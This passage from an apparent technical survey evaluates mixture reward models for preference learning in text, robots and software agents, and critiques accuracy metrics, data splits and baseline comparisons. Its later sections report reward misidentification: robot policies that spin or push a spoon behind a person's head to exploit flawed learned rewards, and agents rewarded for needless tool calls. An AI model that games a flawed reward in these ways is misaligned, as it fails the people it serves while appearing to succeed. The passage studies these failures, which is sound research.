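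The clearest benefit is in the descriptions. Router-based descriptions name a kind of question, such as one about a fictional world, while contribution-based ones can name a preference, such as one for blunt humour over polite replies or for legal answers that cite statutes. Five human judges rated the contribution-based descriptions highest. Some components still overlapped, and on the general collection three of the 20 got the same description, exact adherence to format instructions.

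### Applying the checks to trajectories

All of these measurements come from text, where both responses share a prompt and therefore a set of weights. PrefMoE, the mixture for simulated robots, gives each segment its own weights. Component $k$'s contribution to the score difference is then

$$w_k(\sigma^1)R_k(\sigma^1) - w_k(\sigma^0)R_k(\sigma^0) = \bar w_k\, d_k + \bar R_k\,\big[w_k(\sigma^1) - w_k(\sigma^0)\big],$$

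where $\bar w_k$ and $\bar R_k$ are the component's average weight and average score over the two segments. The first part is the component's judgement of the pair. The second comes from the router and depends on the arbitrary zero point of the component's scores.

The second part can outweigh the first. Suppose a component scores segment A at 6 and segment B at 5, with a weight of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Its contribution is $1.2 - 4 = -2.8$, which favours B even though the component prefers A. The judgement accounts for $+0.5$ and the routing for $-3.3$. Reporting the two parts separately shows which has the larger effect on the prediction. The weight-changing experiment should give both segments the same new weights so that the zero points cancel.

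Sample size is another obstacle. If a task has 2,000 labelled pairs and a tenth are held out, then only 20 of the 200 held-out pairs are in the top tenth by weight for a given component. Accuracy measured on 20 pairs has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to detect most of the specialisation scores above. Repeating the training ten times, with a different tenth held out each time, would give 200 such pairs and an error of about 3 points, provided the researchers can match up components between runs.

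Low correlation can also mislead, because two components can score segments differently and still train the same policy. Suppose one component's reward equals another's plus a bonus at each step, where the bonus is the discount factor times the robot's torso height after the step, minus its height before. With a discount factor close to 1, these bonuses add up to roughly the final height minus the starting height, which can change how segments rank. But adding a bonus of this form, called potential shaping, never changes which policy is best.

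Gleave and colleagues remove such bonuses before comparing rewards. They then compute the Pearson distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Their correction assumes a reward that depends only on a state, an action and the next state, so it doesn't apply directly to PrefMoE's history-dependent components.

Routing patterns are also weak evidence about the components' roles. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), which studies experts inside language models, proves that inputs with similar internal representations must get similar routing. When different models answered the same question, their use of experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than on unrelated questions. PrefMoE's router has two layers instead of the one in that study, but it should also give similar weights to segments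 with similar summaries. It could separate falls from steady running simply because they look different.

### The evidence for PrefMoE's two hopper components

Yuan and colleagues report none of the four checks for PrefMoE. Their project page has demonstration videos but no analysis of the components.

They do write that the weights become nearly equal on the skilled locomotion datasets, in the medium maze and on the door-opening task, but they give no entropy values. If that is true, it weakens their explanation of the results. With equal weights on every segment, PrefMoE is equivalent to one reward function, so routing could hardly have produced its average lead of 3.8 points over PrefMMT on the skilled datasets.

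Yuan and colleagues devote one sentence, hedged with "appears to", to the claim that the two hopper components track gait stability and forward progress. They give no routing weights, component scores or example segments to support it.

The claim that the components learned different preferences would be easy to test, because a program can compute time upright and distance travelled from the recorded states. The gait component's scores should follow time upright more closely, and the other component's scores should follow distance more closely. The most informative pairs are those in which one hopper is steadier and the other goes further. Raising the gait component's weight on both segments should move the predictions towards the steadier hopper, and raising the other component's weight should move them towards the hopper that goes further.

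Passing that test would show that the components learned different criteria, but not that annotators disagree about them, since the labelling instructions asked everyone to consider both. To show disagreement, researchers would have to check whether one component consistently predicts a given annotator's labels better than the other does.

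## Measuring how well the models predict preferences

In most robotics studies, researchers judge a reward model by how well a policy trained on it performs. A more direct test is to hold out some preference labels and check whether the model predicts them. Researchers who work with text do this routinely, but robotics researchers who fit mixtures of reward models have mostly reported policy scores.

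### Accuracy, likelihood, calibration and correlation

Held-out accuracy is the share of preference labels not used in training that the model predicts correctly. The model predicts that the item it scores higher will be preferred, so accuracy depends only on the sign of the score difference.

A model's accuracy depends on how researchers count ties. Suppose that 20 of 100 labels are ties and the model gets 60 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy is 75% if the researchers drop the ties, 70% if they give half credit for each, and 60% if they count each as a miss. Shen and colleagues dropped pairs with equal ratings from their training and test sets, which is common practice. Dropping ties removes some of the most closely matched pairs, so the remaining pairs are probably easier than average.

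Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each label, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. It depends on the model's confidence, so two models with equal accuracy can have very different log-likelihoods. Suppose two models each predict 8 of 10 labels correctly. Model A always gives 80% probability to the item it favours, and model B always gives 99%.

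$$\text{loss}_A = -0.8\ln 0.80 - 0.2\ln 0.20 = 0.50, \qquad \text{loss}_B = -0.8\ln 0.99 - 0.2\ln 0.01 = 0.93$$

Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69, so model B has a worse likelihood than this baseline, even though it is right 80% of the time.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Researchers measure it by grouping predictions of similar confidence and checking how often each group is right. Model A is perfectly calibrated, and model B is overconfident by 19 points. Dividing all of B's score differences by 3.3 would turn its 99% predictions into 80% ones, which would correct its calibration and improve its likelihood without changing its accuracy. Good calibration is not enough, because if annotators choose the second item half the time, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which item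 they will choose.

Some studies report correlation with human labels instead of accuracy. If the labels and the model's choices each favor the first item in half of the pairs, their Pearson correlation is twice the accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. When people rate trajectories one at a time, researchers often use Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the model's scores with the order of the ratings.

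### Splitting by pair, trajectory or annotator

The simplest split puts a random share of the pairs in the test set. Suppose people compare ten trajectories in all 45 possible pairs, and researchers hold out nine. Each trajectory in a test pair will also appear in six or seven training pairs. A model can then predict the test labels well by memorising how often each trajectory won, without learning anything about new behaviour.

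Splitting by trajectory prevents this but leaves fewer usable pairs. If researchers hold out 20% of the trajectories, only 4% of random pairs have both members in the test group, and 64% have both in the training group. Researchers must discard the remaining 32%, which have one member in each group. They should also split robot recordings before cutting them into segments, since neighbouring segments from one recording can be nearly identical.

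*Event2Reward* (2026), a study of robot arm tasks, uses a split of this kind. Its test set has 433 pairs formed from 46 successful and 93 failed trajectories, none of which appear in training. Many pairs share a trajectory, so they are not independent. To account for this, the study computes its error margins with a trajectory bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole trajectories at random and recalculates the accuracy. The accuracy, averaged equally over ten tasks, is 95.0%, with an interval from 89.9% to 99.0%. Pooling all the pairs gives 96.3%, and treating them as independent would give an interval of only about 94.5% to 98.1%.

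To test whether a model works for new people, researchers need to hold out annotators, as in the earlier test for choosing the number of components. The final test should also exclude any labels used to choose a training checkpoint, a component or the number of components.

### Estimating the ceiling

If people disagree, even the best model can't predict every label without knowing who is answering. For one pair, let $m$ be the share of annotators who choose the more popular item. Without knowing who is answering, a model's accuracy on that pair is at most $m$, so its accuracy over a dataset is at most the average of $m$.

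Researchers can estimate the ceiling by asking two people about each pair. They agree with probability

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 = \frac{1 + (2m-1)^2}{2}.$$

If the average agreement is $A$, then the average of $(2m-1)^2$ is $2A-1$. Since $2m-1$ lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of its square and at most the square root of that average. Therefore

$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

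If agreement is 80%, the ceiling on accuracy is between 80% and 89%. It is 80% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, and 89% if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

Applying the same calculation to one person's repeated answers gives the ceiling for a model that is given the person's identity, provided the person isn't just repeating the first answer from memory. The difference between the two ceilings is the most that adapting to individuals can add.

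The average majority share overestimates the ceiling when each pair has only a few labels. If three people each label every pair by tossing a coin, the average majority share is 75%, although no model can predict their labels with better than 50% accuracy. The Uni-RLHF paper includes no repeated labels, so nobody can calculate either ceiling for most of PrefMoE's data.

### Mixtures against single models on text

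The table shows held-out accuracy, in percent, on single text responses. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Shen and colleagues. All the models are built on the same frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. The conventional mixture sets its weights from the prompt without extra penalties, and the fixed mixture uses the same weights for every prompt.

| Test data (all text) | Training data | Single | Fixed mixture | Conventional mixture | MiCRo | Sparse mixture |
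|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, answers on Reddit | SHP | 70.7 | – | 72.9 | 72.6 | 70.2 |
| preference-700K, several sources | preference-700K | 83.5 | – | 84.8 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| HelpSteer2, five attributes | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 76.0 | – | 78.3 | – |
| RPR, nine criteria | RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 (doubtful) | – | 82.2 | – |
| RPR, nine criteria | HelpSteer2 | 77.5 | 78.4 | – | 81.3 | – |
| RPR, nine criteria | preference-700K | 80.0 | 79.0 | – | 81.1 | – |
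| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 and safety data | 87.4 | – | – | 88.7 | – |

In most rows the best mixture beats the single model by one to four points. The exception is RPR when the models also train on RPR, where MiCRo leads by 16 points.

The conventional mixture's 2.2-point lead on SHP is hard to attribute to separate standards. Its weights are nearly equal, so it is almost a single linear function of the frozen model's output, like the single model. Small changes in the weights could still matter if the components' scores differ a lot, but the gain may come mainly from a different training loss.

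The sparse mixture, whose components differ most, is slightly less accurate than the single model on SHP. Wang and colleagues found that the gap was mostly in the academic and professional questions, where the router often didn't give the most accurate component the largest weight. They attribute the gap to the router, since the components could have done better.

On HelpSteer2, MiCRo leads by 2.0 points. It does better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and worse on complexity and verbosity. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of 129 to 185 pairs per attribute, about 800 in all, but the paper lists 643 to 873 per attribute. If two models disagree on a share $m$ of $n$ test pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about $\sqrt{m/n}$. With 800 pairs and 10% disagreement, that is 1.1 points, so the lead is suggestive at best. When the reward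 models are built on an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points.

The fixed mixture's 78.4% on RPR probably comes from training on HelpSteer2, and the correct figure for training on RPR may be much lower. Shen and colleagues report one fixed mixture trained on RPR and another trained on HelpSteer2, and the two have identical accuracies, to four decimal places, on all nine criteria. Two separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a match. In the experiments with the larger model, the fixed mixture trained on RPR reached only 60.6%, close to the single model's 62.2%.

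### The single model's low score on RPR

The single model was trained on RPR's mixed labels without the criteria behind them, so it had to learn one ranking from contradictory ones. It did well on humour (88.1%) and linguistic creativity (86.5%) but worse than guessing on scientific rigour (33.3%), factual accuracy (42.3%) and clarity (47.2%).

The same kind of single model reached 80.0% on the same test after training on preference-700K, a much larger general collection, so changing the training data raised its score by 14 points. MiCRo reached 81.1% with the larger collection. Its remaining lead is about one point, or seven of the 699 test pairs. The standard error of that lead is 1.2 points if the two models' predictions differ on a tenth of the pairs.

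So MiCRo's 16-point lead is real but specific to contradictory training labels.

### Choosing the best component with test labels

MiCRo's best components averaged 92.1% on RPR, compared with 65.9% for the single model, but Shen and colleagues used the test labels to pick those components, which favours any model with several components.

Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose ten components all have a true accuracy of 70%, and researchers test each on 80 pairs. The standard error is 5.1 points, and the highest of ten independent results will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or 78%. Real components make some of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but researchers would still report a gain that doesn't exist.

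Luck in choosing the components can't account for all of the 26-point difference. Choosing each component on half of the labels and scoring it on the other half would remove that luck. The larger problem is that choosing a separate component for each criterion uses information about which criterion applies, which the single model doesn't have. A fair comparison would also have to include the criterion in the single model's input.

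The same selection also helps the ensemble, a competing method, which scores 76.3% on RPR and 74.4% on HelpSteer2 when its best member is chosen for each criterion. MiCRo scores higher, at 82.2% and 78.3%, using its router, which had no access to the test labels.

HyRe, which reweights an ensemble using a few labels from the user, also takes 16 labels for each criterion from the test set. The reported fractions show that Shen and colleagues left those 16 out when they scored it. On clarity, for example, HyRe's 70.3% is 26 of the 37 pairs that remained from 53. This avoids testing HyRe on the labels it adapted to, but it also means that HyRe was scored on a somewhat different set of pairs from the other models. On RPR, HyRe scored 68.2%, MiCRo with its own router scored 82.2%, and MiCRo's components with HyRe's reweighting scored 89.7%.

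### Which models saw the criterion

It is also unclear whether all the models were given the relevant criterion in the RPR tests. Shen and colleagues list only MiCRo as learning from the stated criterion. But they also describe adding the criterion to the test prompts, and they label the full results, including those for the single model, as coming from the "augmented" test set. This suggests that every model was given the criterion at test time but only MiCRo was trained with it.

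A comparison with the paper by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. Both papers report results for ArmoRM, a published reward model that neither group retrained, and the scores in both are consistent with the same number of pairs for each criterion. On the seven criteria they share, ArmoRM averaged 83.8% in the first paper and 42.2% in the second, before any adaptation. On humour it scored 94.6% and 14.3%. A fixed model's scores can only change this much if its input changes, and the obvious candidate is the criterion in the prompt.

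If so, the baselines had access to the criterion, but the comparison was still uneven. MiCRo's router could learn how a criterion should change the preference from 450 labelled examples, while the single model had none. A fairer baseline, which Shen and colleagues don't report, would be a single model trained on the same examples with the criterion in the prompt. ArmoRM had no such examples either and still scored 84.0% over all nine criteria, slightly above MiCRo, but it is a larger model and was trained on ratings of named attributes.

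### Robot trajectories

No study covered here compares the held-out accuracy of a mixture and a single model on people's pairwise labels of robot trajectories. Yuan and colleagues state in their abstract that PrefMoE makes preference prediction more robust, but their tables contain only policy scores. They held out a tenth of the labels to choose the training checkpoint, so they could have reported accuracy on those, though it would have been slightly too high because they chose the checkpoint that fitted them best.

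Zhao and colleagues compared PrefMMT's predictions with human labels on 50 unseen pairs. They did this only for the four of the twelve tasks where training with another model had produced a better policy. That model was the Markovian model on the window-closing task, and Preference Transformer on one maze task and two locomotion tasks. On each of the four tasks, PrefMMT's predictions had a higher Pearson correlation with the labels than the other model's.

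This is weak evidence that PrefMMT follows human preferences better. The competing models led in policy score by 0.1 to 3.5 points, so some of these leads may be due to chance. The results also don't show how the models compare on the other eight tasks. With 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.68.

The coding of the labels may also have distorted the correlations. The confusion matrices use 1 for the first trajectory, 0 for the second and $-1$ for undecided. Pearson correlation treats these codes as quantities, which puts a preference for the second trajectory halfway between a preference for the first and no preference. If the correlations use the same codes, swapping the two trajectories in every pair could change the result. Coding undecided as the midpoint between the two preferences would avoid this.

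Other robot studies do report accuracy, but for single reward models that judge video. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three of these models against human judgements of real robot runs. Evaluators watched several policies attempt the same task and gave each run a score from 0 to 100. For every pair of runs with different scores, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher total reward to the run that the evaluator had scored higher.

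All three models reached 72% to 77% on picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. In one example on the researchers' own hardware, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl, and all three models gave it high rewards even though it hit the bowl. The models had learned from successful demonstrations and altered copies of them, from estimates of task progress, or from general training on images and text, and none had trained on human preferences between good and bad runs.

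Event2Reward's 95.0% is so much higher partly because each of its pairs has a successful run and a failed one, and the correct answer is always the success. Telling success from failure is easier than judging which of two partly successful runs a person would prefer. *Robometer* also uses recorded quality labels as the right answers, with 500 comparisons from each dataset that its model hadn't trained on. Its preference accuracy was on average 27.0% higher than that of RL-VLM-F, a method that asks a vision-language model to compare only the final frames.

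*TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports Spearman correlations with human ratings on 1,000 test cases. Its model reached 0.42 when it scored trajectories one at a time and 0.55 when it compared them in pairs. An earlier model, RoboReward, reached 0.38 and 0.49. The other models in the study also matched human ratings better when they compared pairs, which is a reason not to compare pairwise results with results from separate scores.

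### Agent trajectories

For software agents, the closest test is Plan-RewardBench, which *Aligning Agents via Planning* introduced in April 2026. Its 1,171 pairs cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and handling irrelevant or unavailable tools.

Language models made the labels. Three of them scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. Large disagreements and ties went through a further review, and the researchers discarded cases that were still unclear. They then paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones and kept a pair only if another model, comparing the two directly, also preferred the higher-scoring one.

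Two people also judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on safety. If both people chose each side about equally often, these values correspond to agreement on 86% and 93% of pairs. By the formula above, the ceiling for predicting one person's choice on planning is then between 86% and 92%. The paper doesn't report how often the two people agreed with the language models' labels.

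The researchers tested three types of evaluator. Scalar reward models give each trajectory a score, like the reward models in the robot studies. Generative reward models and general language models read both trajectories and choose one. The researchers ran these two types on each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any bias towards the first or second position.

| Type of evaluator | Number tested | Best average accuracy |
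|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 6 | 69.2% |
| Generative reward model | 3 | 66.5% |
| General language model | 12 | 70.0% |

The average gives equal weight to seven groups of pairs, four of which are about planning. The smallest group, safety, has 51 pairs, and the largest has 361. Pooling all the pairs would raise the best result from 70.0% to about 71.3%. A difference of under one point between the best scalar model and the best language model is too small to matter with this many pairs.

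The two types of model differ more on some groups of pairs. On safety, the scalar models scored between 49% and 59%, while the general language models ranged from 41% to 85%. With 51 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, so the scalar models' results are compatible with guessing. On error recovery, the best scalar model (75.4%) scored about the same as the best language model (74.9%), perhaps because error messages are explicit evidence.

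Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most for models that read two trajectories at once. Some evaluators also scored agents that made unnecessary tool calls above agents that answered directly, and a policy trained on such a reward could learn to make unnecessary calls. The benchmark shows how hard agent trajectories are to judge, but it doesn't show whether several reward functions would help, because it doesn't compare a mixture with a matching single model.

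### Higher accuracy and better policies

The clearest evidence that accuracy can mislead comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 pairs that a program had labelled using the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

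| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward rated the failed policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. On the reaching task, it gave the failed policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failed policy had learned to fold the arm and spin, which the reward model scored highly.

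The feeding task shows how this can happen. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for reducing the signed distance to the mouth predicted the labels almost as well as a reward for reducing the absolute distance. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The test pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs, so testing on them couldn't reveal the mistake.

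Tien and colleagues found no strong relation between validation error and policy performance, and in some cases a more accurate reward model produced a worse policy. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint velocities, from the reaching task raised accuracy slightly and improved the policy greatly.

Reward models for text can also differ widely in accuracy yet lead to nearly equal policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists results for nine strong "on-policy" reward models, broadly those matched to the policy being trained. Their benchmark accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%, but the policies trained on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between accuracy and policy score was $-0.26$. Accuracy was a better guide to best-of-N selection, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The correlation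 there was 0.71, but it drops to 0.35 without the least accurate model.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer one explanation. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, while the effect on training depends on how often the policy produces the responses involved. In the simplest version of their model, the training signal for a response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

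where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's current probability of producing $y$ and $\bar r$ is its current average reward. An error on a response that the policy almost never produces has little effect.

Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose a good response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.5 and 50%, and a bad one has 0 and 49%. The training signal for each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.26 here. The signal is 0.0074 for the good response and 0.12 for the mediocre one, so training pushes the policy towards the mediocre response about 16 times as strongly. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.01, the signals become 0.0099 and $-0.005$, and training favours only the good response. The faulty model ranks two of the three pairs correctly, since Shang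 and colleagues' definition of accuracy counts equal scores as an error, but the policy still initially improves.

They built versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. In text experiments, these usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was still sometimes weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead changes the test data. It reports that accuracy on its personalised pairs correlates much better with policy quality than accuracy on other benchmarks does.

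Wang and colleagues ran a small direct test of whether a mixture's accuracy gains carry over to policies trained on it. They trained language models on the sparse mixture's reward before and after adapting its weights to a criterion. The policy trained after adaptation beat the one trained before it by 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and by 52.0% to 44.5% on scientific rigour. The margin was 7.5 points on both criteria, although adaptation had raised accuracy by 31.0 points on creativity and only 7.5 on rigour.

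A reward model with perfect accuracy on preference pairs can still get the distances between scores wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a text reward model only has to order responses correctly, which is enough to pick the best of several. A robot that faces uncertain outcomes also needs the distances to be right. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. A 50/50 gamble between the worst and the best is worth 1.5 on average, which is better than getting the middle outcome for certain. A model that scores the outcomes 0, 1 and 1.5 ranks every pair correctly, but it values the gamble at 0.75 and so trains the robot to choose the middle outcome instead.

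Collecting labels on the new policy's own behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did, can catch some of these failures. On Tien's reaching task, one reward model had 96.6% accuracy, but a few comparisons between a spinning arm and one that touched the target would have shown that the model was flawed.
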